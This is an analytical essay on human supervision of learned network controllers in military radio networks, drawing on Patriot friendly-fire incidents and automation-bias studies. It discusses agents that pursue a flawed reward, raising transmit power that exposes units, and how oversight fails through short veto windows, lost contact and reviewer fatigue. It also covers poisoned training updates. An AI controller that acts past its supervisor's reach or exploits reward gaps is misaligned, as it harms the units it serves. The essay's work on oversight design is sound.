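# Supervising learned controllers in military networks: human oversight, rule-based overrides and graceful failure

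## Learned control of military networks and how it can fail

A tactical network is the radio and data network that connects military units in the field: soldiers with handheld radios, vehicles, drones, sensors and the command posts that direct them. Many of these nodes cannot reach a command post directly, so they relay each other's messages over several short radio links. The usable links keep changing because the nodes move. *SDN-enabled Tactical Ad Hoc Networks* (2018) describes networks in which even the command centres may be temporary or airborne.

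Tactical networks, like civilian mobile networks, have to cope with movement and heavy traffic, but an enemy may also be trying to disrupt them. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, lists jamming, a mixture of devices, traffic with strict and differing requirements, and possible attacks on the equipment that manages the network. Civilian networks rarely face all of these together.

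Keeping a military network running requires constant small decisions about which route each node's messages take, which channel and transmit power the node uses, and how much it sends now or holds back. Conventional protocols make these decisions by fixed rules, such as using the shortest path. A network-control agent is software that observes the network and makes these decisions itself, often faster than a person could follow.

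Bad choices by a network's controller can kill people if they stop an order from getting through. On 4 March 2002, a US quick reaction force flew to relieve a team under fire on the Afghan mountain Takur Ghar. Headquarters had ordered it to land away from the spot where two helicopters had already taken fire. According to the US Department of Defense's *Executive Summary of the Battle of Takur Ghar* (2002), the aircraft's communications equipment was working only intermittently, and neither the soldiers nor the crews received the order. The lead helicopter flew to the defended spot, where enemy fire brought it down and killed four men within minutes.

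Losing position reports can contribute to friendly fire. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the Navy's findings that Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening, that the system that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and that the two jets were tagged "unknown". The network was only one of several causes. Link 16 had come back some two hours before the launch, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident mainly to poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion. Investigators also found that the watch team wrongly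 believed both Link 16 and the identification system were working.

Even a network that works well can endanger a unit, because an enemy can trace every transmission to its source. *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* (McGovern, 2025) reports that Russian forces have located Ukrainian drone control stations this way and shelled them. In DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission*, two US signal officers who had returned from advising on support for Ukraine described detection and targeting within minutes. The risk grows with time on air, which is the theme of *If You Transmit, You Are Targetable*. McGovern advises armoured units to use the "lowest power setting possible" that still gets the message through. The US Army's vehicle tracking system makes friendly fire less likely, but it transmits continuously while it is on, which exposes vehicles to the enemy. An agent that sets transmission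 power and timing makes this trade-off even if its designer did not consider it.

### How an agent learns to run a network

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the signal quality on its links, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the learned rule that turns an observation into an action, to increase the total reward. The situations the agent meets during training, and how often it meets them, make up its training distribution. The method does not guarantee sensible behaviour in situations outside that distribution.

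According to *Reinforcement Learning for Military Network Control*, a summary from the DAIS research programme, whose members include British and American defence laboratories, conventional optimisation usually oversimplifies the control of large networks. This gives armed forces a reason to be interested in learned control, but DAIS also lists obstacles to learning, including the enormous number of possible states and actions and sudden changes such as a network breaking into fragments. It rates its own techniques at technology readiness level 2 to 3, which on the usual nine-point scale is between a formulated concept and a proof of concept.

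*EdgeAgentX* (Ray, 2025) describes a full system of this kind, tested in simulation. Every node runs its own agent, which observes its battery, its queue of waiting data, its signal quality and nearby allies. The agent then chooses a channel, a power level, a neighbour to forward to, or how much to transmit. During training, a second learned component, the critic, uses all the agents' observations and actions to estimate the future reward from a joint choice. Each agent's policy then shifts towards choices that the critic rates highly. Between rounds of training, a server averages the agents' parameters and sends the result back, so the nodes come to share one policy. In the field, each agent acts only on its local observations.

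All the agents receive the same reward:

R = α · throughput − β · latency − γ · packet loss

Throughput is the data delivered per second, latency is the average delay, and α, β and γ are weights that the designer picks. Ray adds a small penalty when data appears jammed or spoofed. The formula does not include transmit power or the chance that an enemy locates the sender.

In an example with invented numbers, the controller gains one point of reward for each megabit per second of throughput and loses one point for every 10 milliseconds of delay and every two percentage points of packet loss. At low power the network delivers 7 megabits per second with a delay of 25 milliseconds and 4 per cent loss, which scores 7 − 2.5 − 2 = 2.5. At four times the power it delivers 8 megabits per second with 22 milliseconds and 2 per cent loss, which scores 8 − 2.2 − 1 = 4.8, so training will favour high power.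 But in open space signal strength falls with the square of distance, so four times the power doubles the range at which a given receiver can detect the signal. A listening post that could detect the node from 2 kilometres can now detect it from 4. The designer could add a penalty for exposure, but it would have to exceed 2.3 points to change the choice, and someone would have to decide how many megabits per second a unit's concealment is worth.

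The formula also leaves out the purpose of each message. A 200-byte warning contains 1,600 bits, so one second of video at 2 megabits per second counts 1,250 times as much towards throughput. Delivering the order that never reached the helicopters at Takur Ghar would have added almost nothing to measured throughput.

Concealment can be a fixed limit on routing instead of a penalty weighed against throughput. Gillani, Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), some of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, take this approach in *Optimal Routing and Link Configuration for Covert Heterogeneous Wireless Networks*. They consider an enemy listening for transmissions, who can raise a false alarm or miss a real transmission. If the listener guesses at random, the probabilities of the two errors add up to 1. A route is covert at level ε if they still add up to at least 1 − ε. When a friendly jammer emits noise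 of random strength, this requirement becomes a limit on a sum over the route's links. Each link contributes the strength at which the sender's signal reaches the listener, divided by the greatest strength at which the jammer's noise does, and the total must stay below ε. If ε is 0.1 and three links contribute 0.03 each, the total is 0.09 and the route passes. Raising the power on one link by half brings the total to 0.105, and the route fails however much throughput it gains. The calculation assumes that the listener's position is known, which a unit on the move may not be able to count on. *Decentralized Covert Routing in Heterogeneous Networks Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a learned method for choosing covert routes.

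### A jammer, a dead relay and twice the traffic

A second paper supplies a concrete case for thinking about supervision. Ray (2025), in *EdgeAgentX-DT*, adds a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with a real network by live measurements, and trains the agents inside it on artificially generated emergencies. The network has 20 mobile nodes in an area of 5 by 5 kilometres, and they send their traffic over several hops to a gateway. Then three things go wrong:

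- At 50 seconds a jammer starts up near one edge and destroys about 80 per cent of packets within a radius of 1 kilometre.
- From 55 to 85 seconds an emergency broadcast doubles the traffic across the network.
- At 60 seconds a relay that carries much of the multi-hop traffic fails.

Ray compares a shortest-path protocol that does not adapt to jamming, the original EdgeAgentX agents, and the agents trained in the twin.

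| Method | Lowest throughput, against normal | Recovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional routing | below 40% | mostly after the surge | over 5 seconds for surviving traffic |
| EdgeAgentX | about 50% | about 70% by 80 seconds | about twice normal |
| EdgeAgentX-DT | about 70% | about 90% by 70 seconds | about 30% above normal, briefly |

Ray estimates that the twin-trained agents delivered about 50 per cent more data during the emergency than the original agents, and about three times as much as conventional routing.

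These figures are approximate and should be treated with caution. Ray labels one learning curve "hypothetical". The original agents' loss of throughput under jamming is about 30 per cent in the text but 10 to 15 per cent in a graph's caption, perhaps because the two describe different attacks. The twin mirrored a simulated network, so the experiment could not show how well the training carries over to real radios. The generator's sample training scenario, with a jammer at 50 seconds, a node failure at 70 and a traffic surge at 80, closely resembles the test. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of practising an emergency than of how the agents would handle a new one.

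The simulation also had no person watching the agents' actions and no rule that could block them. The coordinator could reject a retrained policy that did badly in the twin, but that is a check on training. When the jammer struck, nodes just outside the jammed area raised their transmit power to bridge the gap, as they had learned to do in training. Ray counts this as a success, and it was one by the measures in the reward, but the simulation provided no way to test whether the increased power would have led enemy artillery to those nodes.

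### Three kinds of agent

Evidence about supervising agents like Ray's often comes from software that does a different job. Radio and routing controllers, including Ray's, make small numerical choices so frequently that a person could hardly approve each one. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) train a transmitter to choose its power, modulation and channel against a jammer that changes its own tactics.

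Learned cyber defenders protect the computers on a network from intruders. In CAGE 2, a widely used simulator, the agent observes four bits of information about each of 13 machines and picks from 145 actions, such as analysing a machine, planting a decoy or restoring a machine to a clean state. A single action matters more here, because restoring a machine can interrupt whatever it was doing. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production use whose responses come from reinforcement learning. Production systems already isolate and reinstall machines without human approval, but they follow fixed playbooks.

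Agents built on language models are the most general kind of learned controller. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) contrasts them with models trained for one optimisation task, because they can plan, reason and call on outside tools. Their open problems include reliability, invented facts and slow responses. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) includes logs, configuration files and network controllers among the tools, and uses a "ladder" of autonomy to set out how much authority an agent has. An agent high on the ladder can draft a configuration change and run security checks on it. A person can read such a draft, unlike a stream of power settings, but it is hard to list the situations covered in a language model's training.

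Results for one kind of system do not automatically apply to another. In an example from the same survey, a conventional network verifier may justify a safety check in principle, but this does not show that a language-model agent has used the check successfully.

### Four sources of failure

Any of these agents can act badly for four different reasons, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

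An agent may face conditions unlike those in its training, which are called out-of-distribution. Ray's original agents had practised jamming and node failures but not this combination, and when the relay failed they had to search hurriedly for new routes. In a starker case from cyber defence, Rice and colleagues ran two published defenders against an attacker that took over machines faster than the standard one and spent more of its time doing damage. One defender's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116 and the other's from 136 to 843, both about sixfold. Unfamiliarity does not explain the whole increase, because a more destructive attacker would increase any defender's losses. But the simulated network and the defenders' policies had not changed, and the defenders' good scores against the standard attacker had not revealed this weakness.

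If the reward is wrong, an agent can do harm even in familiar conditions, as with the transmit power, and a detector for unusual situations would not catch it. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) measured how much the choice of reward matters in a simple simulator with up to 50 machines. Some defenders trained on an elaborate reward with penalties for each compromised machine and for costly actions. Others received only +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all were. Defenders trained on the elaborate reward left 6.2 machines compromised on average, compared with 2.0 for those trained on the simple one.

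In a more realistic simulator the results were mixed. The agent trained with a simple reward again did slightly better on average, with 1.29 compromised machines against 1.41, and the attacker gained high-level access to machines in the critical part of the network far less often (0.33 times per episode against 8.12). But the attacker disrupted the most important server more often (0.28 times per episode against 0.03), and in the worst 5 per cent of cases the simple reward left 3.11 machines compromised against 2.02. Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards, and the average results give some support for this, but a commander who cares most about that server might choose the other agent.

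An enemy may deceive the agent. Ray considers captured nodes that degrade the shared policy by sending corrupted updates during training. With a tenth of the nodes compromised and intermittent jamming, the simulated EdgeAgentX lost about 5 per cent of its performance with its defences on and about 20 per cent without them. An intruder could also feed the twin data showing normal operation, so that the agents would never learn to handle an attack. Deception differs from unfamiliarity because the enemy can choose what the agent observes and make it look normal.

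Finally, actions that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models a jammer that measures the total power on its channel and starts jamming when it passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 watts. One drone transmitting at 1 watt would not trigger the jammer, but two doing so on the same channel would, and checking each drone separately would not reveal the problem.

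Control programs can conflict even without an enemy, as they do in civilian mobile networks, where operators can install programs from different vendors side by side. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes one program that lowers a cell's transmit power to save energy while another raises it to improve coverage. Correcting every conflict may not be worthwhile. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) simulates four such programs and weighs the drawbacks of each intervention against its benefits. By that measure, only about a fifth of the conflicts warranted immediate correction.

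Training agents together helps them coordinate. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (Tao, Baxter and Weaver, 2025) describes simulations in which routers learned to avoid choices that would have suited each of them but slowed the whole network. Ray's shared reward serves the same purpose. This approach does not protect against controllers from outside the group, however. It also creates a new risk, because twenty nodes with the same policy and the same flawed reward are likely to make the same mistake, and a jammer that hits several of them at once will prompt them to make it at the same time.

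### Ray's proposal for first deployment

Near the end of *EdgeAgentX-DT*, Ray briefly suggests that the military could first try the agents in training exercises, with deliberate jamming, and compare them with networks that people manage. The system should fail gracefully, meaning that the most important services continue at a reduced level and people can recover control. It should also have failsafes for bad actions in situations outside its training. For "certain critical decisions", at least early on, there could be a human on the loop, who supervises the agent and can intervene while it acts, or rule-based overrides, which are fixed, readable rules that block or replace an agent's action.

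Ray gives no further details of these safeguards, does not design or test them, and does not define a critical decision. A reasonable definition would cover actions that are hard to reverse, affect many nodes, expose a unit or could cut off the supervisor. The power increase around the jammed area meets that definition, although it looks like a routine adjustment. An agent can turn the power down again within a second, but an enemy who has already located the transmitter will still know where it is. A supervisor would have to spot this danger among the simultaneous choices of 20 nodes, in an emergency that lasts 35 seconds from the first jamming to the end of the surge.

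## What a human on the loop can and cannot catch

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Ray's suggested human on the loop is one such mechanism, in which the agent acts unless a supervising person intervenes. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for approval before each action, so it does not act if the person does nothing. If nobody can intervene, people are out of the loop. They can still review the agent's log afterwards, which may improve the next version of the policy but cannot undo any harm already done.

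*Patriot Wars* (2017), by Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, describes two modes of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop, and Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, and Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. The same crew can change modes at the same console with a single switch.

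Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" to describe people helping to train an agent. In *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, 2025), people suggest actions and add rewards while an agent learns to fend off simulated enemy drones. Their advice speeds up training, but it doesn't let anyone control the agent once it is in use.

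A person who must approve every action but has only half a second for each is a harder case for the definition. This person is formally in the loop, because no action happens without approval. But half a second is hardly enough to read a request and press a key, let alone check whether a higher transmit power would expose a unit. The person will approve good and bad actions at about the same rate, so the approvals do not filter out errors. A better test of control is whether the person would have answered differently if the action had been bad. By that test, this person controls only whether the agent runs at all.

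*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a hypothetical system that reassigns military tasks faster than officers can check them. Approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when officers approve out of habit, so the paper recommends recording each rejection and the reason for it. Even that record is hard to interpret, because a very good agent would also receive few rejections. Hawley, writing about Patriot, argues that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

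### The argument in five premises

The argument for a human on the loop is that a person will stop the dangerous actions a learned policy sometimes chooses. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys research on the teams that monitor the security of organisations' computers. According to the survey, human analysts bring an understanding of context and can recognise threats unlike any in the AI's training. It concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions where security is critical.

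For supervision to make a deployment safe, however, five premises have to hold for each dangerous action:

1. The supervisor receives the information that reveals the danger.
2. The supervisor notices the danger.
3. The supervisor knows a better action.
4. The supervisor acts within the veto window, the time between the first sign of a bad action and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented.
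5. The stop command reaches the agent and takes effect.

If each of the five premises holds 90 per cent of the time when the ones before it hold, the supervisor stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59 per cent of dangerous actions. At 99 per cent each, the figure is 95 per cent. A supervisor who notices only half of the dangerous actions cannot stop more than half, however reliable the other premises are. The premises also tend to fail together. For example, a jammer can delay the reports, fill the screen with alarms and block the stop command at the same time.

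### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries did well against the Iraqi ballistic missiles they were there to intercept. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine such engagements and judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful.

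The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification system and received no answer, most likely because its power supply had failed without warning the pilot and navigator. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

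The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found several contributing causes. The computer's criteria for classifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused their training on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

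Commanders then tried to put a person back in the loop to take a second look before any further launch. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered a unit to bring its launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare for a launch, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at a target that the system has already accepted. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

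The Defense Science Board criticised an operating method that was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. During the 30-day campaign, there were nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights, and the board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. With so many chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board called for more operator involvement and control.

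More control also had a disadvantage. After the second incident, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the particular engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley thinks the decision effectively made Patriot unusable. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

Patriot's operators, like people supervising a learned network controller, had to watch a fast system that was usually right and recognise the rare occasion when it was wrong. But Patriot's engagement software followed fixed logic, and a wrong launch is far more serious than most wrong choices of channel.

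### Receiving the right information

A supervisor often sees the network through the same measurements as the agent, so false reports of normal traffic from a captured node can mislead both. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case also lacked information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. According to the Ministry of Defence, the board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew identify the aircraft as friendly. Two decades later, the watch team on the USS Gettysburg had a related problem, because they wrongly believed their systems were working.

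The best reply is to give supervisors information the agent lacks. The reward in Ray's simulation left out the risk of exposure, but a supervisor who knows where the enemy's listening posts are and which units have orders to stay hidden can see immediately that a power increase is dangerous. A mistake in the reward is therefore the kind of failure a person is best placed to catch, because the person can judge the action by a different standard.

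Deception is harder to catch and requires a separate source of information, such as a radio receiver that does not report through the agent's own network. Whether a human notices a harmful combination depends on how the display groups the data. The two drones that together set off the jammer in the earlier example look harmless on a screen that lists nodes one by one, but stand out on one that adds up the power on each channel.

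### Noticing the error

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Microsoft measured their effect on professionals in a trial of its own security product, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono gave 167 security analysts 25 emails each to sort into malicious and harmless. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdicts with short explanations and was told how often the agent was right. Bono included in each analyst's emails one malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared.

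Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46 per cent of the threats it had wrongly cleared, against 17 per cent for analysts working without it, even though they had been told that about one in twenty of its "not malicious" verdicts was wrong. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they missed the mistake (54 and 48 per cent). The agent seems to have steered the analysts' attention, since they spent more time on the emails it flagged and were quicker to agree about the rest.

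Bono concludes that analysts need not read the emails that the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. This may be a sensible way to save time on routine email. But the analysts still caught 54 per cent of the threats that the agent wrongly cleared, and would have caught none without review. Losing that check matters more if a mistake could reveal a unit's position. Supervisors will tend to pay less attention to a power increase if the agent labels it as routine.

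A second experiment tested people who had more time and could investigate as much as they liked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a fault that they did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

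Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was of little use as a warning. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Neither heart and breathing measurements from a watch nor general patterns of eye movement could reliably distinguish successes from failures, which counts against using sensors to monitor a supervisor's alertness.

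Early experience with an assistant may also affect how much people trust it. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people sorting simulated security alerts with an assistant that was sometimes wrong. People who saw it succeed early often came to accept its recommendations almost automatically, while those who saw early errors tended to keep overruling it even after it improved. Confident wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation. The study is weaker evidence than Bono's trial because it gives no effect sizes, but it suggests that supervisors in a first deployment could stop checking after a quiet first week.

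*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that people who see many confirmation prompts start to approve them without looking, and cites work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers in this way. An enemy could exploit this in a tactical network by using a jammer to set off a long series of minor alarms before the main attack.

None of these experiments involved a person supervising a learned controller on a radio network. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a recent study of cyber defence, did not measure supervision either, because its participants made the defensive choices themselves. The 80 software and IT workers each spent 40 rounds choosing which part of a simulated network to protect from a learned attacker. The figures from email and programming can only suggest how large the problem might be, and supervisors of a tactical network would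 have much less time per decision.

### Knowing what to do instead

A supervisor who sees a mistake still needs the skill to correct it, and automation tends to weaken that skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less ready when it fails. In another example from Patriot, an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track all air traffic had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War.

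In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. If the same is true of networks, a good supervisor is someone who could plan the channels and routes by hand, and familiarity with the agent's control panel is a poor substitute for that skill.

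Even an expert may struggle to improve on the agent. In Ray's emergency, ordering the nodes to lower their power would make them harder to find but could break the link around the jammed area. Whether the order is worth that risk depends on the messages waiting to cross the link.

However, the supervisor does not need to find the best setting and may only need to choose from a few prepared options, such as a power ceiling for one area or a switch to a simpler routing method. This makes the job much easier, provided that the chosen option is safer and the supervisor knows what it will do in the system's current mode. The tactical director in the F-18 case had a reasonable plan but still gave an order that had the wrong effect. A network console should show the current mode beside every command, and no command should be far more dangerous in one mode than in another.

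### The veto window

The timing condition is a sum:

detection time + decision time + transmission time < veto window

Detection time runs from the first sign of the bad action until the supervisor notices it, and includes the delay before a report reaches the screen. Decision time covers understanding the problem and choosing a response. Transmission time is how long the stop command takes to reach the agent and take effect.

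This example uses invented times for the power increase in Ray's emergency. An enemy needs 15 seconds of the stronger signal to locate a node, so the veto window is 15 seconds. The report reaches the screen after 3 seconds, and the supervisor spots it among the other changes 6 seconds later. Checking the map and deciding takes 8 seconds, and the stop command takes 1. The increase is therefore stopped after 3 + 6 + 8 + 1 = 18 seconds, 3 seconds too late.

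An alarm that cuts the 6 seconds to 1 reduces the total to 13 seconds, so the intervention works. If jamming then slows messages to 5 seconds in each direction, the total becomes 5 + 1 + 8 + 5 = 19 seconds, and the intervention fails again. Such a delay is plausible, since conventional routing in Ray's simulation was even slower.

A supervisor's average response time can be within the limit even when some responses are too late. With the alarm and normal message delays, the supervisor has 10 seconds to decide. Someone who takes 6 seconds three times out of four and 14 seconds the fourth time averages 8 seconds, but is too late a quarter of the time. A trial should report how often supervisors miss the window as well as their average response time.

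Holding the action until a person approves it keeps it from causing harm before the supervisor decides. But the weak link then stays weak for the 12 seconds the supervisor takes to decide, about a third of Ray's 35-second emergency. A hold makes more sense for actions whose benefits can wait. For example, a person can often take an hour to read a new router configuration drafted by an agent based on a language model.

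Some systems let a supervisor veto an action late, but this only helps if the supervisor has reason to do so while there is still time. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to do so before the missile hit the F-18. Hawley thinks this judgement relied on hindsight, since the crew probably did not know what they were shooting at.

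Speed is also a main reason for using autonomous agents. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a NATO workshop, envisages agents that respond "far faster than human reaction time", before malware can do major damage or destroy the agents. A faster threat strengthens the case for an autonomous agent but makes a person less likely to be able to stop the agent's mistakes.

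### Supervising 72,000 actions an hour

Agents can also act too often for one person to check everything they do. If Ray's 20 agents each act once a second, they take 72,000 actions an hour. A person who spent 5 seconds on each could check 720 an hour, or 1 per cent, so checking them all would take 100 people. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be about seven dangerous actions an hour, and a supervisor checking a random 1 per cent would see one roughly every 14 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents outpace their reviewers "oversight saturation", and warns that it can set in long before anyone notices a failure.

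A person can usefully supervise three other things:

- **Limits** restrict what the agents may do, such as the highest transmit power in each area.
- **Modes** are overall ways of operating, such as normal running, radio silence or the simpler fallback method.
- **Exceptions** are the few actions that the agents may not take without asking, or that trigger an alarm.

Setting limits in advance gives the supervisor time to think. Before a mission, an officer with a map can take ten minutes to set a low power ceiling near suspected listening posts. In an emergency, the ceiling applies immediately, without anyone having to notice a problem within 15 seconds.

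Exceptions need careful design because they come in clusters. If one action in 10,000 raises an exception, the supervisor sees one about every eight minutes on average, which is manageable. But a jammer could prompt all 20 agents to request more power within a few seconds. Deciding each request separately, at 8 seconds each, would take 160 seconds, far longer than the emergency. The console could instead combine the requests into one question, such as whether to raise the power ceiling in the north-east for the next two minutes.

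A human on the loop who supervises limits and modes has a fair chance of correcting a persistent error, such as agents that keep using too much power in one area, but will usually miss a single bad action that stays within the limits.

### When the supervisor loses contact

A supervisor's commands are least likely to get through when the network is in trouble, which is when intervention is most valuable. A jammer that isolates a group of nodes blocks both their reports to the supervisor and the supervisor's commands to them, so the designer must decide beforehand what the agents will do while cut off.

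| Default on lost contact | Advantage | Danger in Ray's emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with full authority | The agents keep adapting and may restore the link | They raise power and nobody can stop them |
| Continue within tighter limits | The agents keep adapting but expose units less | They may lack the power to get around the jammer |
| Freeze the current settings | Behaviour is predictable | Messages still go to the relay that fails at 60 seconds |
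| Switch to the simpler fallback method | People understand how it behaves | Conventional routing fell below 40 per cent of normal throughput |
| Stop transmitting | The unit is hard to find | Warnings, orders and attempts to restore contact all stop |
| Hand control to someone nearby | A person remains in charge | That person may be under fire and see only part of the network |

The choice depends on which harm is worse for the unit. A hidden patrol may prefer silence, while a team calling for medical evacuation needs the link even if it gives away their position. For most units in a first deployment, tighter limits seem the most reasonable starting point, because the agents can still route urgent messages around the damage but cannot take the actions that expose people most. Full authority is the hardest option to defend, since it gives an untested agent the most freedom when nobody is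 watching.

The enemy can also choose when the agents lose contact with the supervisor. If the agents switch to a weaker routing method whenever this happens, a short burst of jamming on the supervisor's link could degrade the whole network. A commander should check whether an enemy would want to trigger each default.

The nodes also need a way to detect lost contact. The supervisor's station could send a short signal every second, and a node could apply its default after missing three in a row. Tactical links often drop for a moment, so a shorter wait would cause needless switching, while a longer one would leave the agent unsupervised for longer. Each signal also helps an enemy locate the station.

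Another design lets permissions expire. The supervisor allows high power for 30 seconds at a time, and the node returns to low power unless a renewal arrives. An enemy who jams the supervisor's link can then keep the power high for at most 30 seconds. But if software sends the renewals automatically, they show only that the link works, not that anyone is supervising. Renewals and stop commands also need authentication, or an enemy could forge them. The node should confirm that it has carried them out.

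The Tornado shootdown shows how a default can go wrong. The Patriot battery was operating without its own link to headquarters, but the rules still allowed it to fire in self-defence. That was defensible for a crew who believed a missile was coming at them, but it let them fire with a poor picture of the airspace. The Royal Air Force's board counted the battery's autonomous operation among the contributory factors, and the Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

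### Which remedies have measured benefits

Cutting the number of items people must review has the clearest measured benefit, but mainly for speed. In Bono's trial, analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and about 83 per cent of the gain came from the shorter, prioritised queue. Similarly, *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that analysts in a simulated security centre first checked every suggestion from their AI assistant by hand, and later benefited when it filtered out harmless alerts. It also warns that a badly tuned assistant could worsen alert fatigue. Filtering does not help people catch dangerous items that the filter itself removes, and alarms that are often false soon lose their value.

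Displays that explain an agent's behaviour have a weaker record. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a tool for examining learned cyber defenders in CybORG, the software behind the CAGE 2 simulator. At each step, the tool shows the defender's and attacker's actions, and displays the network as the defender perceived it beside the actual network. If the defender ignores a server the attacker controls because it believes the server is clean, someone comparing the two views can see that it lacked information. That problem needs a different repair from a bad choice made on good information. Charts of how often the defender uses each action can also reveal a policy that is stuck repeating one.

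CybORGView works only after training has finished, and it can show the true state of the network only because a simulator provides it. Nobody has that information in a real attack. Tholl and colleagues do not report testing whether the tool helps people catch errors, and the tool cannot show why the policy chose one action over another. It is useful for developers, and an instructor could use its recordings to teach supervisors how an agent fails, but it is not designed for live supervision.

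Explanations can make a supervisor's job harder. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators handle several tasks at once in a simulator, with automation that could take over part of the work. They varied whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons, and whether the aviators chose when to hand over a task or the system forced the change. The aviators had a higher workload and understood the situation less well when the display showed this information. Choosing when to hand over tasks helped them keep track of events and rely on the automation more appropriately.

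Vogl and colleagues recommend simple displays, explanations on demand and handovers by consent. For a network supervisor, this suggests a short alarm with a button for details. However, the experiment was about sharing work with automation, not catching its mistakes. Consent may also be impossible when an agent meets conditions it cannot handle and has to give up control immediately.

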